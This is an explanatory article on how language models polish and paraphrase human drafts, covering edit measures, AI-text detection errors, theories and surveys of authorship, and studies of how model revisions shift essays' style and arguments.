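# Light rewriting by language models and the authorship of human text

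## What happens when a language model polishes or paraphrases a draft

Light rewriting is the use of a language model to change the wording of a text that a person has written, while keeping its content and the order of its points. For example, a student might ask a chatbot to improve the grammar of an essay, or a scientist working in a second language might ask for a smoother abstract. The result falls between a text that a person wrote unaided and one that a model wrote from a one-line request. Teachers, editors and the companies that sell AI-detection software have to treat it as one or the other, or find a way to measure how far it lies between them.

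### Writing the whole text again

A language model is a program that takes in some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The pieces, called tokens, are short words or parts of longer ones. Training to predict the next token is what lets a model write, summarize, translate or rewrite, according to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026). When someone submits a draft with the instruction "polish this", the model processes both, computes probabilities for the first token of its answer, picks one, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the answer ends. Write $S$ for the instruction and draft together and $a_1, \dots, a_L$ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then a product of the single steps:

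$$P(a \mid S) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, S)$$

If a sentence from the draft reappears in the answer, the model has generated it again, token by token, because this procedure has no step for setting good sentences aside.

Copying of this kind is reliable but not perfect. Suppose a model gave the draft's next token a 99 percent chance at every step and chose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. It would reproduce a 50-token passage exactly about 60 percent of the time, and a 500-token page less than 1 percent of the time. Real models can come much closer to 100 percent at each step when the task is to copy. A request to polish, however, raises the probability of wording that differs from the draft.

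A model can also be designed to edit an existing draft directly. *Interactive Text Generation* (2023) compares a model that edits the draft one change at a time and chooses when to stop with a left-to-right baseline that writes each new draft from scratch. Commercial chatbots have mostly worked like the baseline. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Predicted Outputs* describes a way for programmers to get a long text back faster when they want only small changes. They supply the existing text as a guess, and the model gets through the unchanged stretches more quickly. In the page's own example, the programmer wants a single property renamed in a short code file, and the model still returns the entire file. Microsoft documents the same feature in *Predicted outputs (preview)*, where it describes the ordinary alternative as having the model "regenerate all the text from scratch".

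The main exception in these products is an editing window that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in October 2024. OpenAI writes in *Introducing canvas* (2024) that it trained the model to make targeted edits when a user selects a passage, and otherwise to favor rewriting the whole document.

A person who asks a chatbot to polish a draft usually gets back a text in which the model generated every word, including the words the person chose. The whole text is therefore the model's if authorship depends on what generated it, even though a comparison with the draft may show that most of it is still the writer's.

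### From corrected spelling to a full rewrite

The original draft is the text as the person wrote it. A light polish corrects grammar, spelling and small points of wording, and is meant to leave meaning and structure unchanged. A paraphrase restates the same content in different wording, sentence by sentence or as a whole. A full rewrite also changes structure, emphasis or content. All three produce AI-edited text because they start from a human draft, whereas AI-generated text is produced from a prompt alone.

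In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) measure such changes with what they call the edit ratio. This is the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or substitute to turn the draft into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. An unchanged draft has a ratio of 0. The table shows the ratio, ignoring punctuation and capitals, for four invented edits of an invented 40-word passage.

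| Version | Text | Edit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original draft | The council closed our libary on Mondays to save money, but I dont think it saved much. The heating stays on anyway, and the two staff who lost there hours now claim benefits. Somebody should of added that up first. | 0 |
| Spelling and grammar only | The council closed our library on Mondays to save money, but I don't think it saved much. The heating stays on anyway, and the two staff who lost their hours now claim benefits. Somebody should have added that up first. | 0.10 |
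| Light polish | The council closed our library on Mondays to save money, but I doubt it saved much. The heating stays on regardless, and the two staff members who lost their hours now claim benefits. Someone should have added that up first. | 0.20 |
| Paraphrase | The council shuts our library every Monday to cut costs, though I suspect the savings are small. The building still needs heating, and the two employees who lost shifts now rely on benefits. Someone ought to have checked this beforehand. | 0.70 |
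| Full rewrite | Closing a public library one day a week rarely delivers the savings councils expect. In our town, heating costs remain unchanged while two displaced workers now depend on public support. Decisions like this demand a full accounting of costs before, not after, the vote. | 0.98 |

The paraphrase keeps only 12 of the 40 words in place, but it makes nearly the same points as the resident, in the same order. The meaning differs slightly because people who "rely on" benefits are worse off than people who "claim" them. The full rewrite drops the "I" and opens with a generalization about councils that the resident never made.

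The word a writer uses in a request, such as "polish" or "paraphrase", is a poor guide to how much the model will change. Saha and Feizi (2025) built the test set for *Almost AI, Almost Human* by asking models to polish texts to a stated degree, or to edit an exact number of words, without changing the meaning. Models do not follow such limits closely. Shan and colleagues gave three models 1,000 human-written documents and 31 editing instructions, each with a target of 30, 50 or 70 percent change. Only a third of the requests asked for 70 percent, but about 53 percent of the 273,420 edited texts had an edit ratio of 60 percent or more. Only one of the 31 instructions asked for plain correction of spelling, grammar and punctuation, so the figure describes editing in a broad sense and overstates how much models change a text when asked to proofread it.

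The detection company GPTZero encountered the same looseness in two sets of edited texts whose prompts differed by one word, "polish" or "rewrite". Napier describes them in *Behind the Scenes*, an undated post on the company's site. Both prompts led to comparable changes in organization and word choice, though "rewrite" produced larger edits and occasionally replaced entire sentences. One polished version of a news item about Scottish mountain plants follows the original almost clause for clause, changing "led to" into "contributed to" and little else, while another recasts most of the sentences. GPTZero discarded the first as too close to the human text to count as edited. Napier writes that editing a document with AI usually changes most of its sentences.

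In the experiments in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), writers revising their own work made much smaller changes, in varied directions, while models editing the same kind of writing changed it globally.

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a model for estimating how much AI editing a text contains, distinguishes mixed texts that have a boundary between human and AI writing from those that don't. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, every word has one source, and the boundary falls between the paragraphs. If a model paraphrases the person's paragraph, both have contributed to every sentence, and labeling single words "human" or "AI" no longer makes sense. Light rewriting nearly always produces this second kind of text.

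### How often people ask for edits

Thai and colleagues begin by observing that a significant share of requests to language models are for changes to text the user supplies. Their main evidence is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues on more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In about two-thirds of the messages classed as writing, users asked the chatbot to modify existing text.

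"Modify" here covers more than polishing. David Deming, one of the economists on the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most of the writing use was summarizing documents, critiquing op-eds, cutting 1,000 words to 800, or translating. Editing or critiquing supplied text made up 10.6 percent of all messages in the data, while writing of every kind made up 28.1 percent. Requests close to polishing therefore account for at most a little over a third of writing use, well short of two-thirds. The data stop in mid-2025.

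Usage logs also leave out what people do with the answers. In *GPT Editors, Not Authors*, DeHaan, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead looked for stylistic breaks in finished papers on the preprint server arXiv. Model-typical words should cluster if researchers had models write some sections and wrote the others themselves, but should spread evenly if they ran whole papers through a model for editing.

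The team first took 205 papers from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo regenerate their abstracts, introductions and conclusions. Using two-thirds of these pairs, they scored each word $W$ by how much more often it appears in the model's versions:

$$\text{LogOdds}(W) = \log \frac{f_{\text{model}}(W) + 10^{-4}}{f_{\text{human}}(W) + 10^{-4}}$$

Here $f$ is the word's average frequency. "Realm" and "efficacy" score high, and "because" scores very low. They then kept a running total of the scores through each of 2,408 papers from January 2023 to May 2025 and ran a changepoint algorithm, which finds places where the total's trend changes. They raised the algorithm's penalty for declaring a break until no breaks remained, which gave them a measure of how sharply each paper divides into parts.

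As a check, a model added one paragraph to each of a set of human texts. The average break measure was 0.45 for these texts, 0.39 for the untouched texts and 0.34 for fully regenerated ones. The spread within each group was about 0.13 to 0.16, so the measure separates the groups on average but would be of little use for judging a single paper.

In the main sample, after a correction for length, papers with more model-typical wording were no more broken up than the rest (correlation −0.02). DeHaan and colleagues concluded that researchers who use models mostly use them on the whole paper, as they would for editing or translation.

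The title claims more than the method can show. A fully edited paper and a fully generated one would both have an even style, and DeHaan and colleagues say they cannot tell the two apart. Concluding that the uniform papers were edited requires assuming that few researchers submit papers written entirely by a model. A paper with one generated section could also look uniform if a model then polished the whole text. The word scores come from a single old model, and the sample covers three sections per paper on one server. The study does support the narrower conclusion that papers combining generated sections with otherwise untouched human prose seem to be uncommon.

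### Distances, scores and errors

An edit ratio ignores meaning. In the library passage, replacing "money" with "cash" would cost exactly as much as replacing it with "lives". Researchers therefore also compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

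$$d(u,v) = 1 - \cos\theta = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Vectors that point the same way have distance 0, and vectors at right angles have distance 1. For the two-number vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the distance is 0.2. Real embeddings are much longer; one that Thai and colleagues use has 4,096 numbers. A faithful paraphrase can have a high edit ratio and a small cosine distance.

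Both measures require the original draft, which a teacher or editor seldom has. A detector needs only the finished text. It scores how likely the text is to have come from a model, often on a scale from 0 to 1, and the user sets a threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A false positive is a human text that scores above the threshold, and a false negative is an AI text that scores below it.

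If a detector marks 5 of 100 human texts and 80 of 100 AI-generated texts as AI, its false-positive rate is 5 percent and its false-negative rate is 20 percent. Precision (P), the share of marked texts that are AI-generated, is 80 out of 85. Recall (R), the share of AI-generated texts that the detector marks, is 80 out of 100. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.86 here. The best possible F1 is 1.

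Suppose we add 100 lightly polished drafts and the detector flags 40 of them. Their flag rate is 40 percent however they are classified, but the detector's error rates depend on whether polished drafts count as human or AI writing. If they count as human, the 40 flags are mistakes, and the false-positive rate rises from 5 to 22.5 percent. If they count as AI, the 40 flags are correct, the 60 unflagged drafts are misses, and the false-negative rate doubles to 40 percent.

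AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it still depends on which texts are labeled AI. Shan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 14 features of style, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, and got an AUROC of 0.97 for human against AI-generated text but 0.80 for human against AI-edited text.

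The library passage raises three questions. Who is the author of the paraphrase if the complaint is the resident's but most of the wording is the model's? Could a detector identify the model's involvement from the finished version alone? At what point between correcting four words and adding a new argument should a school or a journal stop treating the text as the resident's own?

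## Who counts as the author of a rewritten text

A person who writes a letter alone chooses the words, supplies the ideas, decides when the letter is finished and is responsible for its claims. The word "author" can cover all four roles because one person fills them. When a language model rewrites the letter, different parties may fill different roles, so who counts as the author can depend on which role is used as the test.

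### Words, ideas, control and responsibility

The model generated every word of the corrected library complaint and of its paraphrase, but generating a word differs from choosing it. If "library" appears in the model's output because it was in the draft, the resident chose it, just as a person dictating a letter chooses the words a typist puts on the page. The resident also chose the four words whose spelling the model corrected, since each correction produced the word the resident was trying to write. If authorship depends on who chose the words, the corrected letter is the resident's, while most of the paraphrase, which kept 12 of 40 words, is the model's.

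The ideas in the paraphrase are still the resident's, apart from the slight shift from "claim" to "rely on". The full rewrite combines the resident's ideas with a generalization about councils that the model added.

Control depends on what the resident did with the new version before sending it. One resident might compare the two texts and put "claim" back. Another might paste the answer into an email unread. If the first resident compared the texts but changed nothing, the two letters would be identical, and no one could tell from the finished text which resident had checked it. A resident who approves the whole letter also has not necessarily decided on every part. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) summarizes work by Kim and colleagues suggesting that AI may have little influence on a user's overall direction and more on small decisions that users do not always recognize. A resident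 would surely notice if the model had turned the complaint into praise, but might well miss a small change such as "rely on".

Responsibility is the easiest of the four to assign. If the council replies that it turns the heating off on Mondays, the resident who signed the letter has to defend the claim or withdraw it, and a model can do neither. But the resident would be just as responsible for the full rewrite, or even for a letter that a model generated from a one-line request, so being responsible for a text doesn't show how much of it a person wrote. Conversely, as *When No One Owns the Judgment* argues, a record of who contributed what cannot determine who is responsible when an AI-shaped judgment causes harm, because that depends on the obligations and norms of the setting.

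The resident counts as the author of the spelling-corrected letter under all four tests. For the paraphrase, the resident counts as the author based on ideas and responsibility, and also on control if the resident checked the result, but the model does based on words.

### Copy-editors, ghostwriters, translators and plagiarists

People divided these roles among themselves long before language models existed. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) describes how, in publishing, developmental editors work on the big picture while copy-editors revise grammar, spelling and wording. Writers often acknowledge their editors in books but seldom list them as authors. This is a good precedent for light polish but a weaker one for a paraphrase, since a copy-editor who replaced 28 of every 40 words would be doing a different job. Copy-editors also commonly mark each change for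 the author to accept or reject, whereas a chatbot usually returns a clean text, and the writer has to find the changes.

A ghostwriter chooses most of the words and gets no credit. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) notes that the practice is common in autobiographies, political speeches and some academic fields, including medicine. A politician who supplies the position, approves the speech and answers for it in public meets every test of authorship except choosing the words, and few listeners feel deceived. Medical ghostwriting has a much worse reputation. Readers of a clinical paper use the names on it to judge who did the work and can vouch for it, and a hidden writer with a financial interest may have shaped the conclusions as well as the sentences. The objection to ghostwriting therefore depends heavily on what readers take the name to mean.

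Translation goes furthest in changing a text's words while keeping its ideas. A translated novel may share almost no words with the original, yet the novelist remains its author and the translator gets credit as translator. *Revisiting computer authorship* (2026) reports a survey in which 500 people in 2017–18 and another 200 in 2024–25 read a short news text on Finnish elections. They were then told that a bot had produced it and that a man named John Smith had translated the names of the political parties into English. Only 3.8 percent in the earlier survey and 4.5 percent in the later one picked Smith as the author. One respondent called him "a minor author" because a translator's choices affect how readers interpret a text. Smith translated only a few names, however, so the result is weak evidence of how readers see people who translate whole books. The later respondents may also not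 represent readers in general, since 84 percent held a master's degree or doctorate.

The last comparison is with a student who restates every point of an article in new words and hands in the result without naming the source. Schools call this plagiarism even though the student chose the words, controlled the text and answers for it, and took only the ideas from someone else. Plagiarism rules protect the credit that a writer owes to a source, and they would be trivial to evade if rewording removed the need to give credit. *A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) likewise lists plagiarism in scientific articles among the cases where content matters most and a paraphrase should not change who the author is.

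The first writer is not the author of every later paraphrase. If the student cites the article, the paraphrase is no longer plagiarism, and nobody would call the article's writer the author of the student's sentences. The article's writer keeps a claim to the ideas, while the student gains one to the wording. Similarly, the complaint remains the resident's however a model rephrases it, and the model's part in the phrasing is a separate matter. The council has little reason to care about that part, but a writing teacher or poetry judge has good reason to, because they want to know how the person writes. In those settings, a model that paraphrases a text is a second contributor alongside the original writer.

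| Text | Chose most of the words | Supplied the ideas | Controlled the result | Answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with corrected spelling | Resident | Resident | Resident | Resident |
| Paraphrased letter | Model | Resident | Resident, after checking it | Resident |
| Fully rewritten letter | Model | Resident and model | Resident, after checking it | Resident |
| Copy-edited book | Author | Author | Author | Author |
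| Ghostwritten speech | Ghostwriter | Politician | Politician | Politician |
| Translated novel | Translator | Novelist | Mostly translator | Novelist for the story, translator for accuracy |
| Student's uncredited paraphrase | Student | Writer of the source | Student | Student |

### The medical editors' criteria

Medicine has turned responsibility into a working rule. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations for medical journals, including a section on who may sign a paper. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* lists four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them:

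1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version for publication;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

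Responsibility alone is a weak test of authorship, and combining it with the other criteria fixes this. A department head who had no part in a paper but offers to take the blame for it fails the first two criteria. ICMJE states that general supervision of a research group is not enough for authorship, and neither is language editing or proofreading. People who did only that belong in the acknowledgments.

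ICMJE's rules exclude chatbots from authorship because a chatbot cannot answer for a paper's accuracy, originality or integrity. ICMJE holds humans responsible for everything they submit and asks them to review and edit AI output and to report AI writing assistance in the acknowledgments. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January.

A scientist who runs a trial, drafts the paper, has a model paraphrase it, and then checks and approves the result meets all four criteria, and the model's help goes in the acknowledgments. If the model instead wrote the first draft from the scientist's results and the scientist reviewed it critically, the scientist still seems to qualify, because the second criterion can be met by either drafting or critical review. None of the criteria requires an author to have chosen the words. Under these criteria, authorship is decided the same way for a polished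 paper and a machine-drafted one, and readers learn about the difference through disclosure.

The ICMJE criteria suit a field in which the data and their interpretation are the main contribution. They would suit a creative-writing course badly, since a student who supplied a plot and critically reviewed a model's story could meet an equivalent of all four. Even in medicine, applying the criteria means judging whether a contribution is "substantial", and no one has put a number on that. ICMJE itself notes that statements of who did what leave open how much contribution, and of what quality, makes someone an author.

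### One word at a time

The ship of Theseus puzzle shows why "substantial" is hard to define. Plutarch wrote that the Athenians preserved Theseus's ship by replacing its planks as they decayed, and that philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. Tripto and colleagues apply the puzzle to text, with words as the planks, and ask who the author is after a model paraphrases it. They point out that AI researchers assume whichever answer fits their purpose. Researchers who paraphrase texts to expose weak detectors treat the original source as the author, while those who have models rewrite human texts to build collections of AI examples treat the model as the author.

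Tripto and colleagues pair each solution of the Ship of Theseus puzzle with a theory of authorship. If the ship's identity lies in its design and purpose, it survives new planks, and a text whose ideas survive keeps its author. If its identity lies in the original planks, the real ship is the one reassembled from them elsewhere, and paraphrasing changes the author. If both ships are Theseus's in different senses, authorship is shared. To support the view that authorship changes, they also draw on Roland Barthes's essay "The Death of the Author", reasoning that the paraphrasing tool actively transforms the text. But Barthes argued that a text's meaning rests with its readers rather than with its writer's intentions, which is no reason to treat whoever last reworded the text as its author.

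A deeper problem with the analogy is that the ship puzzle is about whether a thing stays the same, while authorship is a relation between a text and the person who made it. A novelist who rewrites every sentence of a first draft has produced a different text and is the author of both. So the resident can concede that the paraphrase is a new text without conceding that it has a new author. The resident's original draft is also still in the file, so it doesn't have to be reassembled like the ship's old planks.

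The difficulty that carries over is about small steps. Philosophers call it the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap: removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, yet removing them all does. Let $A(n)$ mean that the library letter is still the resident's after a model has replaced $n$ of its 40 words. Then:

$$A(0), \qquad A(n) \rightarrow A(n+1) \ \text{for every } n < 40, \qquad \text{therefore } A(40)$$

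The first premise is plainly true, and the second seems hard to deny, since it would be odd if replacing the 23rd word changed who the author was. Yet the conclusion is that the resident is the author of a text that contains none of the resident's words. The argument also works in reverse. If we start with the model's 40 words, grant that the resident is not their author, and assume that restoring one original word never changes that, then after 40 steps the resident is not the author of the original draft. A student could carry out the forward version by asking a model ten times in a row for a polish as light as a copy-editor's.

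One reply is that authorship comes in degrees. In *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, Khosrowi, Finn and Clark hold that collectives create the outputs of generative AI, and that each member's claim depends on the nature and significance of its contribution. The members include users, AI systems, their developers and the people who produced the training data. On this kind of view, the second premise is slightly false at every step, and 40 small losses of authorship add up to a large one. If the resident lost one fortieth of the authorship with each replaced word, they would have 30 percent of the authorship of the paraphrase.

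But it would be 30 percent only if we count words. The figure is close to 100 percent if we count ideas, and there is no rule for combining the two. An overall degree needs weights for wording, ideas and control, and people who disagree about whether the paraphrase is the resident's usually disagree about those weights. Many decisions are also all-or-nothing, so a teacher who learns that an essay is 30 percent the student's still has to accept or reject it.

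An agreed threshold would settle such cases, even if it were somewhat arbitrary. A voting age of 18 is tolerable because everyone knows it in advance, although nobody becomes wise on that birthday. Tripto and colleagues propose something similar for paraphrase, a measure of how well a rewrite preserves authorship, with a threshold beyond which authorship changes. They also say that authorship depends on the task, so content should decide it for a scientific article and style should decide it when detecting AI text. In their experiment with repeated paraphrasing, style changed much more than content.

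The same paraphrase can therefore count as the resident's for one purpose and the model's for another. These verdicts are consistent as long as each stays in its own setting, but people tend to apply them in others. A detector's threshold, for example, separates texts by their resemblance to a model's writing. A school that treats a score above the threshold as proof that a student did not do the work is using a measure of style to judge ideas and effort. How well a stipulated line works depends on how closely its use matches the purpose it was drawn for.

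The remaining reply is that counting replaced words is the wrong test. Replacing "money" with "lives" can change the complaint more than 20 well-chosen synonyms would. People already accept that someone can be the author of a translated or ghostwritten text after choosing few or none of its words, and the medical editors' criteria do not require an author to choose the words. On this view $A(40)$ is not absurd, because the letter is still the resident's if all 40 replacements preserved what the resident meant and the resident approved them.

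This view handles the older practices better than its rivals do, but the same puzzle arises with claims. A model could replace the letter's claims one at a time, first the heating, then the two employees, until the resident had approved a letter about something else. Relying on control alone doesn't help much, because a person who clicks "accept" on every change has only minimal control over the outcome and contributes nothing to it. And in a poem or a condolence letter, the wording is much of what the writer has to give, so an account of authorship can't always ignore it.

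### How people assign credit

People's ordinary judgments of authorship show which of the tests they use, though they can't resolve a philosophical puzzle. He et al. surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company. Each imagined writing a text at work with a partner, either an AI system (77 respondents) or a human colleague (78), and then assigned credit for different kinds of help. The scale ran from −3 (the respondent is the sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to +3 (the partner is the sole author). Averages below −2.5 meant no credit for the partner, those from −2.5 to −1.5 an acknowledgment, and those from −1.5 to −0.5 secondary authorship.

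| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Improved readability and clarity | −2.04 | −1.63 |
| Revised tone and style | −1.83 | −1.45 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Turned the respondent's notes and ideas into cohesive writing | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Wrote the full text | 2.05 | 2.70 |

Spelling correction by an AI earned no credit, which agrees with all four tests. Help with clarity or tone, the items closest to a paraphrase, earned an acknowledgment, and new ideas earned secondary authorship. Respondents seem to care mainly about ideas in these cases, but wording apparently also counts for a lot when the AI produces all of it. When the respondent supplied the notes and ideas and the AI only wrote them up, the average answer was almost exactly equal authorship. Answers to that item varied widely, with a standard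 deviation of 1.54 on a seven-point scale.

The AI usually got less credit than a human for the same work. Some respondents explained this by comparing AI to a spell-checker, and others by pointing to the person's responsibility for prompting, reviewing and publishing. The sample came from a single company, and nearly a third of the respondents built, designed or studied generative AI for a living. The wording of the scenarios ("you're writing...") also probably led respondents to give themselves more credit.

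People may say that a text belongs to an AI and still not name the AI as its author. Draxler and colleagues ran two experiments in 2022 with postcards written by GPT-3, an early large language model. In the first, each of 30 people wrote one postcard themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI-written one, chose one of three AI-written ones, and received one with no say in it. They then uploaded all four to a website and filled in an author field for each. They tended to say that the three AI-written cards belonged to the AI, yet for each of those cards only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author field.

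The editing condition is close to the sorites in reverse, because a person adds words to a machine's text of 100 to 200 words. Ownership of the edited cards did not differ significantly from ownership of the cards people only received, although 30 participants is too few to rule out a modest difference.

In the second experiment, 96 people each received two postcards, one supposedly written by an AI and one by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. When choosing the author from a list, 71 credited the AI and 79 credited Sasha. Draxler and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but their test statistic of 31.92 is impossible, because the test cannot exceed 8 with those counts. The gap is better treated as small and uncertain. The difference between the experiments is larger. At most 23 percent credited the AI when filling in a blank field, compared with 74 percent when choosing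 from a list. Other features of the design also changed, but how people are asked to name the author may matter as much as what they believe about authorship. Neither experiment started with a human draft, so both apply to light rewriting only by analogy.

Whether the person or the AI writes first seems to affect how strongly the person feels that the text is theirs. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool that helps people write supportive replies in online mental health communities. One participant felt most secure in owning a reply after writing it first and then having the AI strengthen it, while several who edited text supplied by the system described themselves as proofreaders. These interview remarks suggest that light rewriting preserves ownership better than generation does. But sentence-level help can weaken ownership too. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), 176 people wrote an email unaided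 and then two other documents with sentence-level AI suggestions available on request. Their sense of ownership was 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale for the assisted documents. Fitting the suggestions to a sample of the person's own writing reduced the drop by about 0.43 points. The unaided task was always the email, so some of the drop may come from the kind of document.

Readers and writers may also disagree about when AI use needs to be disclosed. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people in the United States one short scenario each, from either the reader's or the writer's side, and asked whether the writer needed to disclose using AI. They varied how closely the final text followed the AI's output, how deliberately the writer steered the AI, whether the writer could have produced similar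 work alone, and how much effort the writer made.

Readers' odds of answering "yes" were about 2.6 times as high when the writer used the AI's output directly, and about 71 percent lower when the writer deliberately steered the AI. Words and control, two of the four tests, therefore both mattered. Effort made no significant difference, although people often cite it as a reason to call a text their own.

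In scenarios where the writer gave the AI little guidance, writers' odds of calling disclosure necessary were 79.7 percent lower than readers'. Steering had opposite effects on the two groups, and when the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI toward it, Fang and colleagues estimate that writers' odds were only about 5 percent lower. Someone who asks for a polish of a finished draft already has such a plan. Writers and readers may therefore disagree much less about light rewriting than the 79.7 percent figure suggests, though none of the scenarios described exactly that case. Saying that a writer should disclose help is also a weaker claim than saying that the writer is not the author.

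Most of these studies rely on people's own sense of what they contributed, and their questionnaires often combine different tests of authorship. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) asked participants to rate whether they felt like the author, whether they were the main contributor to the content and whether they were totally accountable, then averaged the three answers into one ownership score. The answers were closely correlated, with a reliability coefficient of 0.907 out of a possible 1, which suggests that people experience authorship as one thing even where its parts could be separated.

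A writer's feeling of authorship can also be wrong. *When AI Blurs the Boundaries of Contribution* (Treuillier and Lalanne, 2026) used existing records of people writing with a language model to compare users' impressions of their authorship with their actual share. Those who relied heavily on the AI tended to misjudge their share, more so than those who used it less. A teacher who asks students how much of an essay is their own may therefore get the least accurate answers from those who used AI the most.

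## What paraphrasing does to meaning and style

Researchers have compared texts before and after a model polishes or paraphrases them, and tested whether software can still identify the original writer. Both kinds of evidence show large changes in style, mostly in the same direction whatever the text. Changes in meaning are smaller and harder to measure, partly because a few altered words can reverse a claim.

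### Essays that take no side

In the first of two experiments in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to work without a language model. The other 55 could use a chatbot, GPT-4o mini, however they liked. Before analyzing the essays, the researchers divided these 55 by how much they had used the chatbot. Twenty-eight had generated less than 40 percent of their text with it, according to their own reports and the chat records. The remaining 27 counted as heavy users.

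Another model, GPT-4o, then labeled each essay as arguing for, arguing against or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than in the group without a model, rounded to "nearly 70%" in the paper's abstract. This is a relative increase, not the share of essays that were neutral or of people whose minds the chatbot changed. If 30 percent of the unaided essays had been neutral, for example, the share among heavy users would have been about 51 percent.

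The figure doesn't apply to light rewriting either. One heavy user assembled an essay from AI-generated text, asking the chatbot for an introduction, a paragraph on financial stress, a paragraph on research and a conclusion. The 28 lighter users wrote essays that resembled those of the group without a model, and they rated their essays much as that group did.

Even for heavy users, the cause of the neutrality is uncertain. The researchers randomly chose who had a chatbot, but the participants decided how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may have relied on it more, and might have written neutral essays without it. Comparing all 55 people who had a chatbot with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but the 68.9 percent figure excludes the lighter users.

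Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the unaided writers rated theirs, but both groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

One of the lighter users did something close to ordinary polishing, pasting in a finished essay and asking how to make it clearer. In the draft, the participant had asked whether the saying "Money can't buy happiness" is factual and continued, "It may depend on how happiness relates to other factors in your life." The participant adopted the chatbot's suggested opening, "Understanding the relationship between money and happiness may depend on various factors". This is a different and vaguer claim, because our understanding, rather than the truth of the saying, now depends on other factors. The participant may not have noticed the difference.

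### How people and models revise the same essay

The second experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* is more informative about rewriting because it starts from human drafts. It uses a collection of essays from 2021, before ChatGPT, by 86 university students who each wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft's claims, evidence and wording, and the student revised it. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all small, fast models, so they could compare each model's revisions with the student's.

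A two-dimensional map of the embeddings of every version shows each revision as an arrow from the draft to the revised essay. The two dimensions come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The students' arrows are short and point in many directions. The models' arrows are longer and nearly parallel, and they end in an area that contains no human-written essay.

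The shared direction is informative because it separates the part of an edit that responds to a particular essay from the part that doesn't. Write $d_i$ for the arrow of essay $i$. The average arrow over $n$ essays is

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

Suppose four students revise their drafts, moving them by (0.1, 0), (−0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). The average change is zero, as we would expect if each student was fixing different faults. Now suppose a model moves the same drafts by (0.4, 0), (0.2, 0), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.1). The average is (0.3, 0), about as large as the typical change to a single draft, so most of the change to each draft is one the model would have made to any of them.

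Essays can all shift in the same direction without becoming more alike, just as points on a map stay the same distance apart if they all move equally far in the same direction. Showing that the essays have become more alike requires separate evidence that they have moved closer together.

Word counts show some of the changes that the arrows represent. One measure compares how often each word occurs before and after revision, with 0 meaning no change. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude, the mildest of the three models, averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. When asked for general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and used 57 to 90 percent more adjectives, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 percent. The models also used 37 to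 54 percent more positive emotional words and 24 to 38 percent more negative ones.

These changes are mainly stylistic, but some edits also change the argument. One student listed four objections to self-driving cars, including that the cars would take profits from other industries and cannot always make a decision, before concluding that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. GPT-5 mini's revision reaches the same conclusion, but replaces the objections with a remark that the technology is "imperfect" and needs regulation. It also calls continued investment and deployment "the responsible course", which the student didn't recommend. The researchers write that models frequently changed a student's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count.

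### Grammar corrections and "minimal" edits

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that the large shifts persist even when the models are told to make minimal edits, which it describes as edits "that make only necessary corrections". But according to its appendix, the instruction the models received was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." A model that follows this instruction will produce a paraphrase or a full rewrite. The vocabulary measurements are consistent with this. With the expert's comments attached, the three models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 on the measure of changed vocabulary, and Claude replaced more words under the "minimal" instruction than in its general revisions. The results are useful evidence about rewriting a whole essay at the same length, but not about light polish.

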